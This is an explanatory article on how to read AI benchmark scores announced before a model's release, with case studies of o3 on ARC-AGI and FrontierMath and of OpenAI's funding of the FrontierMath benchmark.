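# Benchmark results announced before a frontier AI model's public release

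## What is a pre-release benchmark result, and what can it tell outsiders?

AI developers often publish a model's test scores before releasing it. A pre-release result is such a score, or any other published demonstration of ability, from a model the public cannot yet use. The preview version is the model, with its settings, that produced the result. The released version is whatever the developer later offers the public under the same name or as its successor. The two can differ considerably, and outsiders can rarely run the preview version, so readers of a pre-release result must spend much of their effort finding out exactly what the developer tested.

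### How a model gets its score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond has 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong high-school students, has 15 problems, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems. An evaluator sends each task to the model with a prompt (the written instructions), collects the output and marks it. A short program picks out the chosen letter in multiple-choice answers, a set of tests runs the model's code, and a second language model often grades free-form answers. The score is normally the percentage of tasks the model got right. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or Anthropic's own version of it (AECI), combines many benchmarks into one number.

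Even in the simple case, the test setup can vary. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that runs and collates benchmarks, compares four software packages for running GPQA Diamond. The packages use different prompts and default temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). When Epoch varied both for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so chance alone can produce a spread of that size.

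Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, have made scores even harder to interpret. OpenAI introduced one called o1 in September 2024 and trained it with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behavior that earns a reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. A tester can therefore partly determine a reasoning model's score by choosing how much test-time compute (the computing used when the model answers) to allow.

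### Why one model has many scores

A model's name doesn't identify which version a developer tested. One project yields many checkpoints, which are saved states of a model during or after training. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) defines a checkpoint more strictly for evaluators, as "the exact model object under test". Two checkpoints can differ greatly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one became the first model to solve both of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practicing attacks) from start to finish, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues note in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

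The same researchers measured how much the computing budget affects scores. On five benchmarks, they gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. They also added data from two cybersecurity tests. Scores rose substantially on several of the benchmarks. Newer models also tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can hide much of the progress from one generation to the next.

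Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, retries and checks. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. Engineers at Anthropic also noticed that a momentary spike in memory use can make the test system stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

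The number of attempts is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model answers correctly with one attempt each. A majority vote, also written cons@N, means sampling many answers to a question and submitting the most common one. Best-of-N means producing N answers and keeping the one judged best; the term also covers testing N models and keeping the best of them. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gives these percentages:

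| Benchmark and method | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, majority vote of 64 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |

The names are misleading because the public got o1-preview, an early version, while the headline scores belonged to o1 itself, which was unreleased. On the AIME, o1 also reached 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. o1 therefore had three legitimate scores on the same exam, spanning almost 20 points. On GPQA Diamond, voting added less than a point to o1's score but five points to o1-preview's, which put o1-preview ahead even though it was the weaker model.

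The meaning of a best-of-N score depends on how the final answer is chosen from the attempts. OpenAI's scoring function had to choose without knowing the correct answer. If the tester chooses using the answer key, the score shows only that at least one attempt was correct, which is a much weaker finding. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that testers should report how they combine attempts, because the method changes what the test measures. The paper comes from government evaluators in ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union.

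Announcements often omit how a model was run to get its score. *Live blog* (Willison, 2024) transcribes a slide of AIME accuracy from OpenAI's December 2024 livestream presenting its next model, o3. The slide gave 56.7% for o1-preview, 83.3% for o1 and 96.7% for o3. The first two figures exactly match September's majority-vote scores, but the transcription gives no number of attempts, so readers could not tell from it whether o3 had answered each problem once or 64 times. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) asks that benchmark reports identify both the checkpoint and how the tester ran it, which would have shown how many attempts o3 made. Introducing its draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

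Finally, a score means little if the model was trained on the benchmark's contents, because it may do better on them than on unseen problems of the same difficulty. A held-out set, meaning test questions whose answers the developer has not seen, guards against this. NIST started a testing program on this principle in 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the program's aim as preventing any advance exposure of models to the test data. Developers sometimes use the term "held-out" more loosely. *Introducing Gemini* (2023), by Pichai and Hassabis, cites results on an "internal held-out dataset" of coding problems that Google had kept off the web, though Google itself had the answers.

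### Three kinds of pre-release result

Some pre-release results are product previews, in which the developer shows scores and says a release will follow. OpenAI announced both o1 and o3 this way. Outsiders can eventually test the released version and compare its scores with the earlier ones, though they have to allow for changes made in between.

Others are research results with no product planned. Alongside o1, for example, OpenAI described a model that it had trained further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, but it did not offer anyone access to that model. If the developer never releases a model like this, outsiders can judge it only by its published outputs and the developer's claims.

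A developer can also release a model only to selected users. Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos Preview to the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff could run their own tests and publish the results. The public still cannot repeat those tests, but the company selling the model is no longer the only source of results. A model can move between these categories over time.

Before 2023, laboratories routinely published scores for language models they did not release. DeepMind's Gopher, which dated from December 2020, had 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reported its results on 152 tasks a year later. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison, but its fact sheet stated, "We will not make this model available publicly." Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters,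 followed in April 2022. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reported that it outscored earlier large models, including Gopher, on 28 of 29 English-language tasks. Outsiders could use neither PaLM nor Gopher at the time. In March 2023, Google began to let selected developers build on a version of PaLM that its *PaLM API & MakerSuite* (2023) described as "an efficient model" in size and capabilities, with others to come. The newsletter Synthedia, in *Google Lays Out Generative AI Challenge to OpenAI and Microsoft*, judged that this was clearly not the 540-billion-parameter version.

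On December 6, 2023, Pichai and Hassabis, who ran Google and its DeepMind laboratory, announced that Gemini Ultra had set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks and promised to release it later. It scored 90.0% on MMLU, a 57-subject knowledge test, which Google had run in a new way. That day the public got Gemini Pro, a smaller model. Ultra was still going through safety checks and further training, and Google planned to show it to selected customers and safety experts first. The Decoder cautioned at the time that independent testers still had to confirm the scores. Ultra became available on February 8, 2024, nine weeks after the announcement, in a subscription costing $19.99 a month. Hsiao (2024), in *Bard becomes Gemini*, wrote that Google had further refined the underlying model before launch. The released version was therefore probably not quite the model that produced the December scores.

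### Four claims that readers merge

A pre-release score can support four different claims, and readers tend to infer all four from a single result: that some system reached the score once, that it can do so reliably, that it can do so at an affordable price, and that an equally capable product is coming soon.

A pre-release result best supports the claim that some system once reached the score, and there is some reason to believe developers about this. Epoch AI compared laboratories' own GPQA scores for top models with its own reruns, which it could do only for models it had access to, and found no statistically significant differences. But the claim is limited. OpenAI's contest model scored 213 points at the informatics Olympiad under the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, which put it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal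 threshold. The higher score shows that the model could produce gold-level solutions, but not that it could identify which of its solutions those were.

Measuring a model's reliability requires repeated trials. On the AIME, o1 solved an average of 11.1 problems out of 15 with single attempts. A model that nearly always solves the same eleven problems could get that average, and so could one that solves any given problem about three times in four, but users would find the two very different. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends several trials per question, with average accuracy as the measure of typical performance and worst-case figures for judging risk. Announcements usually give the average, though some don't explain what their number represents.

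A majority vote of 64 takes roughly 64 times as much computing as a single answer, and best-of-1,000 takes about a thousand times as much, plus the computing needed to judge the answers. A developer can do that for 15 exam problems, but hardly for every question from millions of customers. If a developer reports only a score, readers have to guess how much computing produced it. OpenAI did show results at two computing levels for o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and the score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with more computing, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024).

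How soon a product will follow depends mostly on the developer's plans and has little to do with the score. Gemini Ultra was released nine weeks after its results were announced. PaLM took eleven months, and outside developers then got a smaller model. Gopher's makers ruled out a release. Even a stated plan can be vague. At the o3 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company planned to launch the smaller o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 "shortly after that". The same day Goldman, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (2024), reported that OpenAI had not confirmed a public release date. The matching lag is the time from a pre-release result until a publicly available model, which may well be a competitor's, equals it. This lag is the better measure for someone who wants to know when the ability itself will be in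 general use.

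## What did o3 score on ARC-AGI before release, and what did the released version score?

OpenAI's pre-release ARC-AGI results for o3 are unusually easy to compare with the released model's because the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark, tested both versions. In December 2024, a preview version scored 75.7% with a smaller computing budget and 87.5% with a very large one. In April 2025, the released version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, and a high-effort run completed later reached 60.8%. By then OpenAI had confirmed that the two versions were different models. The drop therefore doesn't suggest the December scores were false, but they were a poor guide to how the released model would score.

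### The puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the benchmark in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a new rule from a handful of examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, typically three. A single unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to find it and apply it to a new grid. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* describes a puzzle that o3 failed, in which the solver had to draw a line between single blue squares and turn every rectangle it crossed blue. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colors, and a language model receives them as digits. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorized solutions shouldn't help, and none requires language or specialist knowledge.

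*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the 1,000 puzzles of this first version, now called ARC-AGI-1. Of these, 400 are easy ones for training and 400 are harder ones for public evaluation. Another 100 are fully private, and ARC Prize runs contestants' programs on them without an internet connection. Models like o3 run only on their developers' servers, so ARC Prize can't test them offline and uses the last 100 puzzles, which are "semi-private", for them instead. It doesn't publish these puzzles, but it has to send them to the companies whose models it tests. It had already sent them to OpenAI's servers to test GPT-4o and o1-preview.

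ARC Prize compares each semi-private score with the score on the public evaluation puzzles. If the scores differ by more than ten points, it treats the result as overfitted, meaning that the system has adapted to particular puzzles instead of learning to solve puzzles in general.

Before o3, GPT-4o had scored 5% on the semi-private set and o1-preview 18%. The best entry, a purpose-built system by Jeremy Berman, had reached 53.6%. Two people who tried the fully private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but the average participant in later testing scored 64.2% on the public evaluation set.

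### The December 2024 test

Chollet described the test in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A "sample" here is a separate attempt at a puzzle.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| Public evaluation (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
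| Public evaluation (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

ARC Prize ran the test, but it set both computing levels "at OpenAI's direction". The higher level used about 172 times as much computing as the lower. Chollet didn't describe how the system produced a final answer from many samples. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), understood the method to be a majority vote. So did the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024).

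In both semi-private runs, o3 averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample. The higher-compute run used more computing because the model made far more attempts, not because it reasoned for longer in each one. The extra attempts raised the score by almost 12 points, or about five points for each tenfold increase in computing.

OpenAI had also trained the preview version on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easy puzzles. The rules allowed this, since the training set is meant to teach solvers the format and basic concepts. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so outsiders couldn't tell how many points it added. In April 2025 ARC Prize described the training data more loosely, as 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 "dataset", which could also include evaluation puzzles. The December description is probably the accurate one, since it specified the training set.

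The preview version passed the overfitting check, with public and semi-private scores about seven points apart at the lower computing level and four at the higher. This is decent evidence that o3 hadn't simply learned the public puzzles. It isn't evidence against a leak of the semi-private ones, because such a leak would make the gap smaller, as ARC Prize now explains in its testing policy.

### What the test cost

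Estimates of the cost per puzzle at the higher level have ranged from about $3,400 to more than $30,000, although the number of tokens never changed. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by another model's price, and it has since switched models twice. The table shows the cost per semi-private puzzle at each price.

| Stand-in price | Per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
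| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1, from December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| o1-pro, from March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| o3-pro, from December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize at first gave no cost for the larger run. A month later, its *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) listed average costs of $20 and $3,400 per puzzle. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to an estimate based on the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute used, according to Dataconomy (2025).

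That change multiplied every estimate by ten and led to headlines such as Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gave $200 and $20,000. The second figure doesn't fit the first, since 172 times $200 is about $34,000.

The current estimates use $80 per million tokens, the price of o3-pro, a more expensive version of o3 that OpenAI released in June 2025. At that price, the two semi-private runs would cost $2,680 and $456,000. These figures are based on the retail price of a related product, and OpenAI's own spending on the computing is unknown. Using the released o3's initial price of $40 per million output tokens would halve both totals.

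The $66,772 that ARC Prize's table lists for the smaller run on the public set is plainly out of date. At $80 per million, the run's 111 million tokens cost about $8,900. Willison recorded the original December 2024 figure as $6,677, almost exactly a tenth of the one listed now. Willison (2025) also noted that o1-pro cost 15 times as much as o3, or $600 per million tokens, and 111 million tokens at that price cost $66,600. ARC Prize evidently missed this row when it replaced the o1-pro price. The public-set token counts are also puzzling, because they differ by a factor of only 86 between the two computing levels.

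Whether o3 met the leaderboard's spending limit depended on the assumed price. Interconnects quotes a rule that capped spending at $10,000 for the 500 semi-private and public evaluation puzzles combined. The two smaller runs cost about $8,700 at o1's price, and ARC Prize gave o3 first place. The same runs would have cost nearly $87,000 at o1-pro's price. ARC Prize kept the 75.7% score on its leaderboard anyway, but left off the 87.5% score because of its cost. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

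### The retest

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and ARC Prize published its first results for the released model six days later in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*. By then there was also a harder benchmark in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles often combine several interacting rules. The table compares the versions of o3 on the semi-private sets of both benchmarks. The high-effort rows come from ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, first published in June 2025.

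| Version and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) |
| Preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 15–20% (estimate) |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| Released o3, high effort | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| o3-pro, high effort | 59.3% | 4.9% |

The preview's ARC-AGI-2 figures are weak evidence because ARC Prize (2025) extrapolated them from the puzzles that the two benchmarks share. Chollet and colleagues also regard any ARC-AGI-2 score below 5% as noise, so the benchmark can't distinguish the cheaper preview setting from the released model at low or medium effort. The gap between the preview and the released model is much clearer on ARC-AGI-1, even though a score on 100 puzzles has a standard error of four or five points.

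ARC Prize gave five differences between the preview and the released version:

1. OpenAI released a different model from the one it had submitted in December.
2. The preview version handled only text, while the released version also accepts images.
3. OpenAI doesn't offer users of the released version as much test-time compute as the preview had.
4. OpenAI trained the preview version on ARC puzzles. It did not train the released version on them directly, though that model had probably met some, since many are on the web.
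5. OpenAI tuned the released version for chat and other product uses.

All five changed at once, so the retest can't show how much each contributed. The computing budget probably accounts for much of the difference. ARC Prize lists a cost of $0.50 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle for the released o3 at high effort. Willison (2025) reported that OpenAI cut o3's price to $8 per million output tokens on the day it released o3-pro. ARC Prize's table includes o3-pro, so the $0.50 may reflect the new price. If so, o3 used around 60,000 tokens per puzzle, less than a fifth of what the preview used at its cheaper setting.

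Computing may not explain the whole gap, however. o3-pro cost eight times as much per puzzle as o3, presumably because it does more computing for each answer, but it scored no better. The ARC training, or some other difference between the models, may also have mattered. Running the preview version with six samples but without the ARC training would have helped settle this.

### How missing answers change a score

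The first attempt to test o3 at high effort went wrong in an instructive way. In April 2025 it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 semi-private puzzles, and 82% of those were correct. That is about 30 correct answers, which supports very different scores depending on what one assumes about the other 63 puzzles:

- If the tester ignores them, o3 scores 82%.
- If the tester counts them as wrong, it scores about 30%.
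- If o3 would have solved every one, it would have scored about 93%.

The 82% score comes from 37 puzzles that were not a random selection. ARC Prize found that accuracy was highest among the answers that came back first, and that models with less computing also tended to fail the puzzles for which no answer came back. So although 82% lies between the preview version's two scores, it does not show that the released model was as good as the preview. ARC Prize published the partial result with a warning and kept it off the leaderboard.

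Counting the missing answers as wrong would also have been misleading, because o3 scored 60.8% when ARC Prize completed the run. If its results on the first 37 puzzles were the same in the completed run, o3 must have solved about 31 of the other 63, or just under half. The smaller model o4-mini also scored much higher than that method would have suggested. It first returned 29 answers, 89% of them correct, which gives a score of 26% if the missing answers count as wrong. It later scored 58.7%.

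The test software was partly responsible for the missing answers. It waited for each answer over a single connection, and ARC Prize had constant timeouts at high effort. A missing answer could therefore mean that o3 was still working when the connection closed.

According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize counts missing answers as wrong when there are only a few. The 53% score at medium effort counts seven missing answers as wrong, so the true score could be as high as 60%. That uncertainty is tolerable, but with 63 answers missing, the only sound option was to run the test again.

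### What survived of Chollet's conclusions

Chollet's main conclusion in December 2024 was that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which earlier language models could barely do. He called this a "genuine breakthrough". The retest supports a weaker form of this claim. Without direct training on the puzzles, and with far less computing, the released model scored roughly ten times as high as GPT-4o. Chollet had also argued that GPT-4 could not have achieved such results with any amount of extra computing. Later evidence supports this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper introducing its third benchmark, reports that models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

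The kind of ability the scores measure is harder to determine. Brute-force search programs from the first ARC contest, in 2020, together solved 49% of the private puzzles, so a score of around 50% doesn't by itself require anything like human abstraction. Mitchell doubted that even the December scores required it. She recalled a neural network that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. She wanted o3 tested on variations of each puzzle and on the same concepts in other settings, to find out whether it had grasped the concepts behind the puzzles, but the retest included neither kind of test.

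In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted in January, Chollet wrote that passing the benchmark shows a system has some fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) but "says rather little" about how much.

Chollet's suggestion that o3 was "arguably approaching human-level performance" on ARC-AGI holds up better on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2. At high effort, the released version came close to the average participant's 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, although people earned that score on the somewhat easier public set. On ARC-AGI-2, the average participant scored 60% and o3 scored 6.5% at best. Chollet's December report was most accurate in predicting this weakness. He wrote that o3 was not artificial general intelligence, that it still failed some very easy puzzles, and that it might score under 30% on the new benchmark even with a large budget.

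His account of how o3 worked has fared worst. He guessed, and labeled it speculation, that the model searched through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged them, much as a chess program searches through moves. Lambert replied that o3 could be a single language model trained with reinforcement learning and sampled many times, and that only hearsay supported anything more complex. The token counts support Lambert's explanation, since 56,000 tokens is a plausible length for one long chain of reasoning. But they don't rule out some search within each sample, and the retest couldn't settle the question. In April 2025, ARC Prize still described its explanations of o3's performance as speculative.

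Chollet also believed that systems like o3 depended on reasoning examples written or labeled by human experts. Within six weeks, ARC Prize found evidence against this when it tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1, which had learned partly from such examples, scored 15.8%, and R1-Zero, which had not, scored 14%. ARC Prize concluded that reasoning models can do without human examples in subjects where a computer can check the answers. Both scores were far below o3's, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether o3 needed human examples.

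Chollet's main claim in December 2024 was that o3 fixed the fundamental limitation of language models, their inability to recombine what they know when they meet a new problem. By January 2026 he had narrowed that claim. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that reasoning models remain tied to the subjects their training covers. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that recent models have probably trained on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for the colors, although the prompt had not mentioned that code. High scores from later models are therefore poor evidence that Chollet was right about o3.

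He was right that the cost would fall quickly. By late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize had estimated that the o3 preview would get about half that score on the same benchmark with thousands of dollars to spend on each puzzle.

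## Why did the released o3 score about 10% on FrontierMath after a claim of 25%?

The most likely reason is that OpenAI ran the preview version of o3 with far more test-time compute, and probably a stronger scaffold, than Epoch AI used to test the released version. OpenAI's December 2024 chart also included a lower figure for o3, close to Epoch's later result. No outside tester has published a FrontierMath score for the preview version, so OpenAI is the only source for the 25% figure. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had most of the answers, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this.

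### The benchmark

FrontierMath is a collection of original, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The first 300 problems come in three tiers, which Scientific American describes as undergraduate, graduate and research level. About a quarter of the problems are in the easiest tier and a quarter in the hardest. Expert mathematicians can need hours or days to solve a problem. Epoch has published ten as examples and keeps the other 290 private, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026).

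A program marks FrontierMath answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current procedure, in which the model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number. The model gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. It doesn't have to prove its answer, so the problem writers try to choose answers that are hard to guess.

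### The claim and the retest

At the o3 livestream on December 20, 2024, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath. He said OpenAI could get over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in a news report republished by BusinessGhana. OpenAI's chart showed 2.0% for the previous best model and 25.2% for o3.

The bar for o3 had a darker part that stopped at 10% or less and a lighter part that continued up to 25.2%. OpenAI didn't explain the difference. When it released the smaller o3-mini in January 2025, OpenAI (2025) used shading on an AIME chart to show a majority vote of 64 answers. The darker part of the o3 bar was therefore probably the score with one attempt, and the lighter part the gain from voting or another use of extra computing, but this is a guess. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch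 didn't know what the higher figure meant, and that it could reflect an extreme amount of computing, tools, scaffolding, majority voting or a combination.

Voting could plausibly make that much difference on this benchmark. If the answer is a large and unusual number, wrong attempts will tend to produce many different numbers. The right answer can then win the vote even if the model finds it in only 10 of 64 attempts, because no wrong answer comes up as often.

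Two days after o3's release in April 2025, Epoch published its own result of about 10%. Epoch had already found a similar gap for o3-mini. The table lists the main scores from both testers.

| Model | Tester | Conditions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, preview version | OpenAI | "aggressive" test-time compute | 25.2% |
| o3, preview version | OpenAI | not explained (darker part of the bar) | 10% or less |
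| o3, released version | Epoch AI | Epoch's scaffold | about 10% |
| o3-mini, high effort | OpenAI | Python tool, first attempt | over 32% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Epoch AI | Epoch's scaffold | 11% |
| o4-mini | Epoch AI | Epoch's scaffold | 15–19% |

The o4-mini range comes from TechRepublic (2025). OpenAI described its o3-mini figures as provisional.

### Testing the explanations

Chance can't explain the gap. The standard error of a score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. OpenAI's 25.2% was probably on an early set of 180 problems, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Epoch's 10% was on 290 problems, which gives 1.8 points. The 15-point gap is about four times the standard error of the difference, which is about 3.7 points. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 comparisons. This calculation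 treats the two sets as separate samples, but they probably overlap heavily, which makes chance an even worse explanation.

The change of problems may have lowered the score, as Epoch suggested, but it could explain most of the drop only in an extreme case. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. (No whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives 25.2%, so OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a slightly different set.) If Epoch's 290 problems included all 180 and o3 could solve none of the other 110, it would still have scored 15.5%. If the ten problems that Epoch made public had also all been among the 45 that o3 solved, the score would have fallen to 12%. That is close to Epoch's result, but nothing published suggests that o3 could solve almost none of the added problems. For o3-mini, the same two assumptions give 20% and 17%, both well above the 11% that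 Epoch measured.

OpenAI's explanation was that it had changed the model. At the April launch, Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the production version was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed than the one OpenAI had shown in December, and warned that benchmark results might differ as a result. The ARC-AGI retest supports him, since ARC Prize also reported that the two were different models. But the o3-mini results make it doubtful that this was the main cause. On the day it released o3-mini, OpenAI published a score of 32% for that model, but Epoch got only a third as much. One commenter suspected that this score also came from OpenAI's best internal version of o3-mini, which would weaken this argument.

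There is more direct evidence for test-time compute. Chen mentioned it when he announced the score, and Glazer later obtained the written reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run, which he called extremely long. In it, the model corrected many of its own errors and backtracked repeatedly before settling on an approach. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that level of performance from the model.

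The scaffold may also have raised OpenAI's score. According to the o3-mini announcement, that model scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, with an open-source scaffold called Agentless, and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools, which the company said represented "maximum capability elicitation". The 22-point difference may not carry over to mathematics, but it shows that OpenAI had software that could get much more out of the same model. Access to Python is unlikely to have been the advantage, since Epoch's setup also provides it.

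The lower figure in OpenAI's chart is the best evidence that the way OpenAI ran the model is enough to explain the whole gap. That figure presumably came from the same model and problems as the 25.2%, but it was at least 15 points lower. At this less generous setting, the preview version did about as well as the released version did in Epoch's test. It is fairer to criticize OpenAI for promoting the higher number without saying how many attempts, how much computing or which tools had produced it than to accuse it of inventing the result, which the lower figure makes hard to argue.

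### Who owned the problems

OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms in January 2025. OpenAI had the problems and solutions for all but a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

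The public knew none of this before the day of the o3 announcement, and Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI, according to meemi, the pseudonymous AI safety researcher whose post made the funding an issue. The fifth acknowledged OpenAI's support, and Epoch posted it about seven hours before the o3 livestream. Epoch's agreement required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the benchmark launched in November, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch didn't say that OpenAI had the answers.

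The agreement did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch told some of them but not others, without naming the company, and many didn't know who was paying. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements, and meemi reports that Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them in online editors, to prevent leaks. Meemi was certain that some would have declined if they had known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell them.

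When OpenAI announced its score, Epoch couldn't check it independently because the held-out set of 50 problems wasn't finished. Besiroglu at first described the set as an existing safeguard, but Glazer called it a set "we are developing", and Epoch's statement confirmed that it was still incomplete. Glazer said he believed OpenAI's result but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

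OpenAI had a conflict of interest. It stood to gain from a high score on a test that it owned, it ran the test itself while holding most of the answers, and it had a say in when the public would find out about this. But this doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers.

There are some reasons to think OpenAI didn't use the FrontierMath problems to raise o3's score. It had agreed not to train on them, though only verbally, and outsiders can't check whether it kept its word. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". If true, this also rules out repeatedly using the scores to decide which version of a model to keep, which can help a developer even without training on the test. Meemi, who had passed on a rumor that OpenAI used the problems to choose between versions, found the denial plausible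 because OpenAI had received them only a few months before it announced o3. A model that had memorized hundreds of short answers would also probably have scored far higher than 25%.

Training on the answers also would not easily explain the later drop. Epoch's retest used many of the same problems, so the released version should have benefited too, unless OpenAI had trained only the preview version on them. OpenAI did treat the two versions differently in this way with the ARC puzzles, but there is no published evidence that it did so with FrontierMath.

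Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which covers a much later OpenAI model than o3, reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the 53 that Epoch had held out. On Tier 4, a later set of harder problems, it did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 25% of them compared with 55% of the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 53 held-out problems in the main set, the comparison could easily miss a ten-point advantage. It also can't show what OpenAI did with o3 more than a year earlier.

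### Reading a score on problems nobody can see

Even if the 25% was entirely honest, outsiders would have struggled to interpret it, as Matolcsi (2025) argued from his own experience in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The o3 announcement alarmed Matolcsi, who had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The next day he asked Glazer about it, and Glazer said he expected a model with that score to win IMO gold easily.

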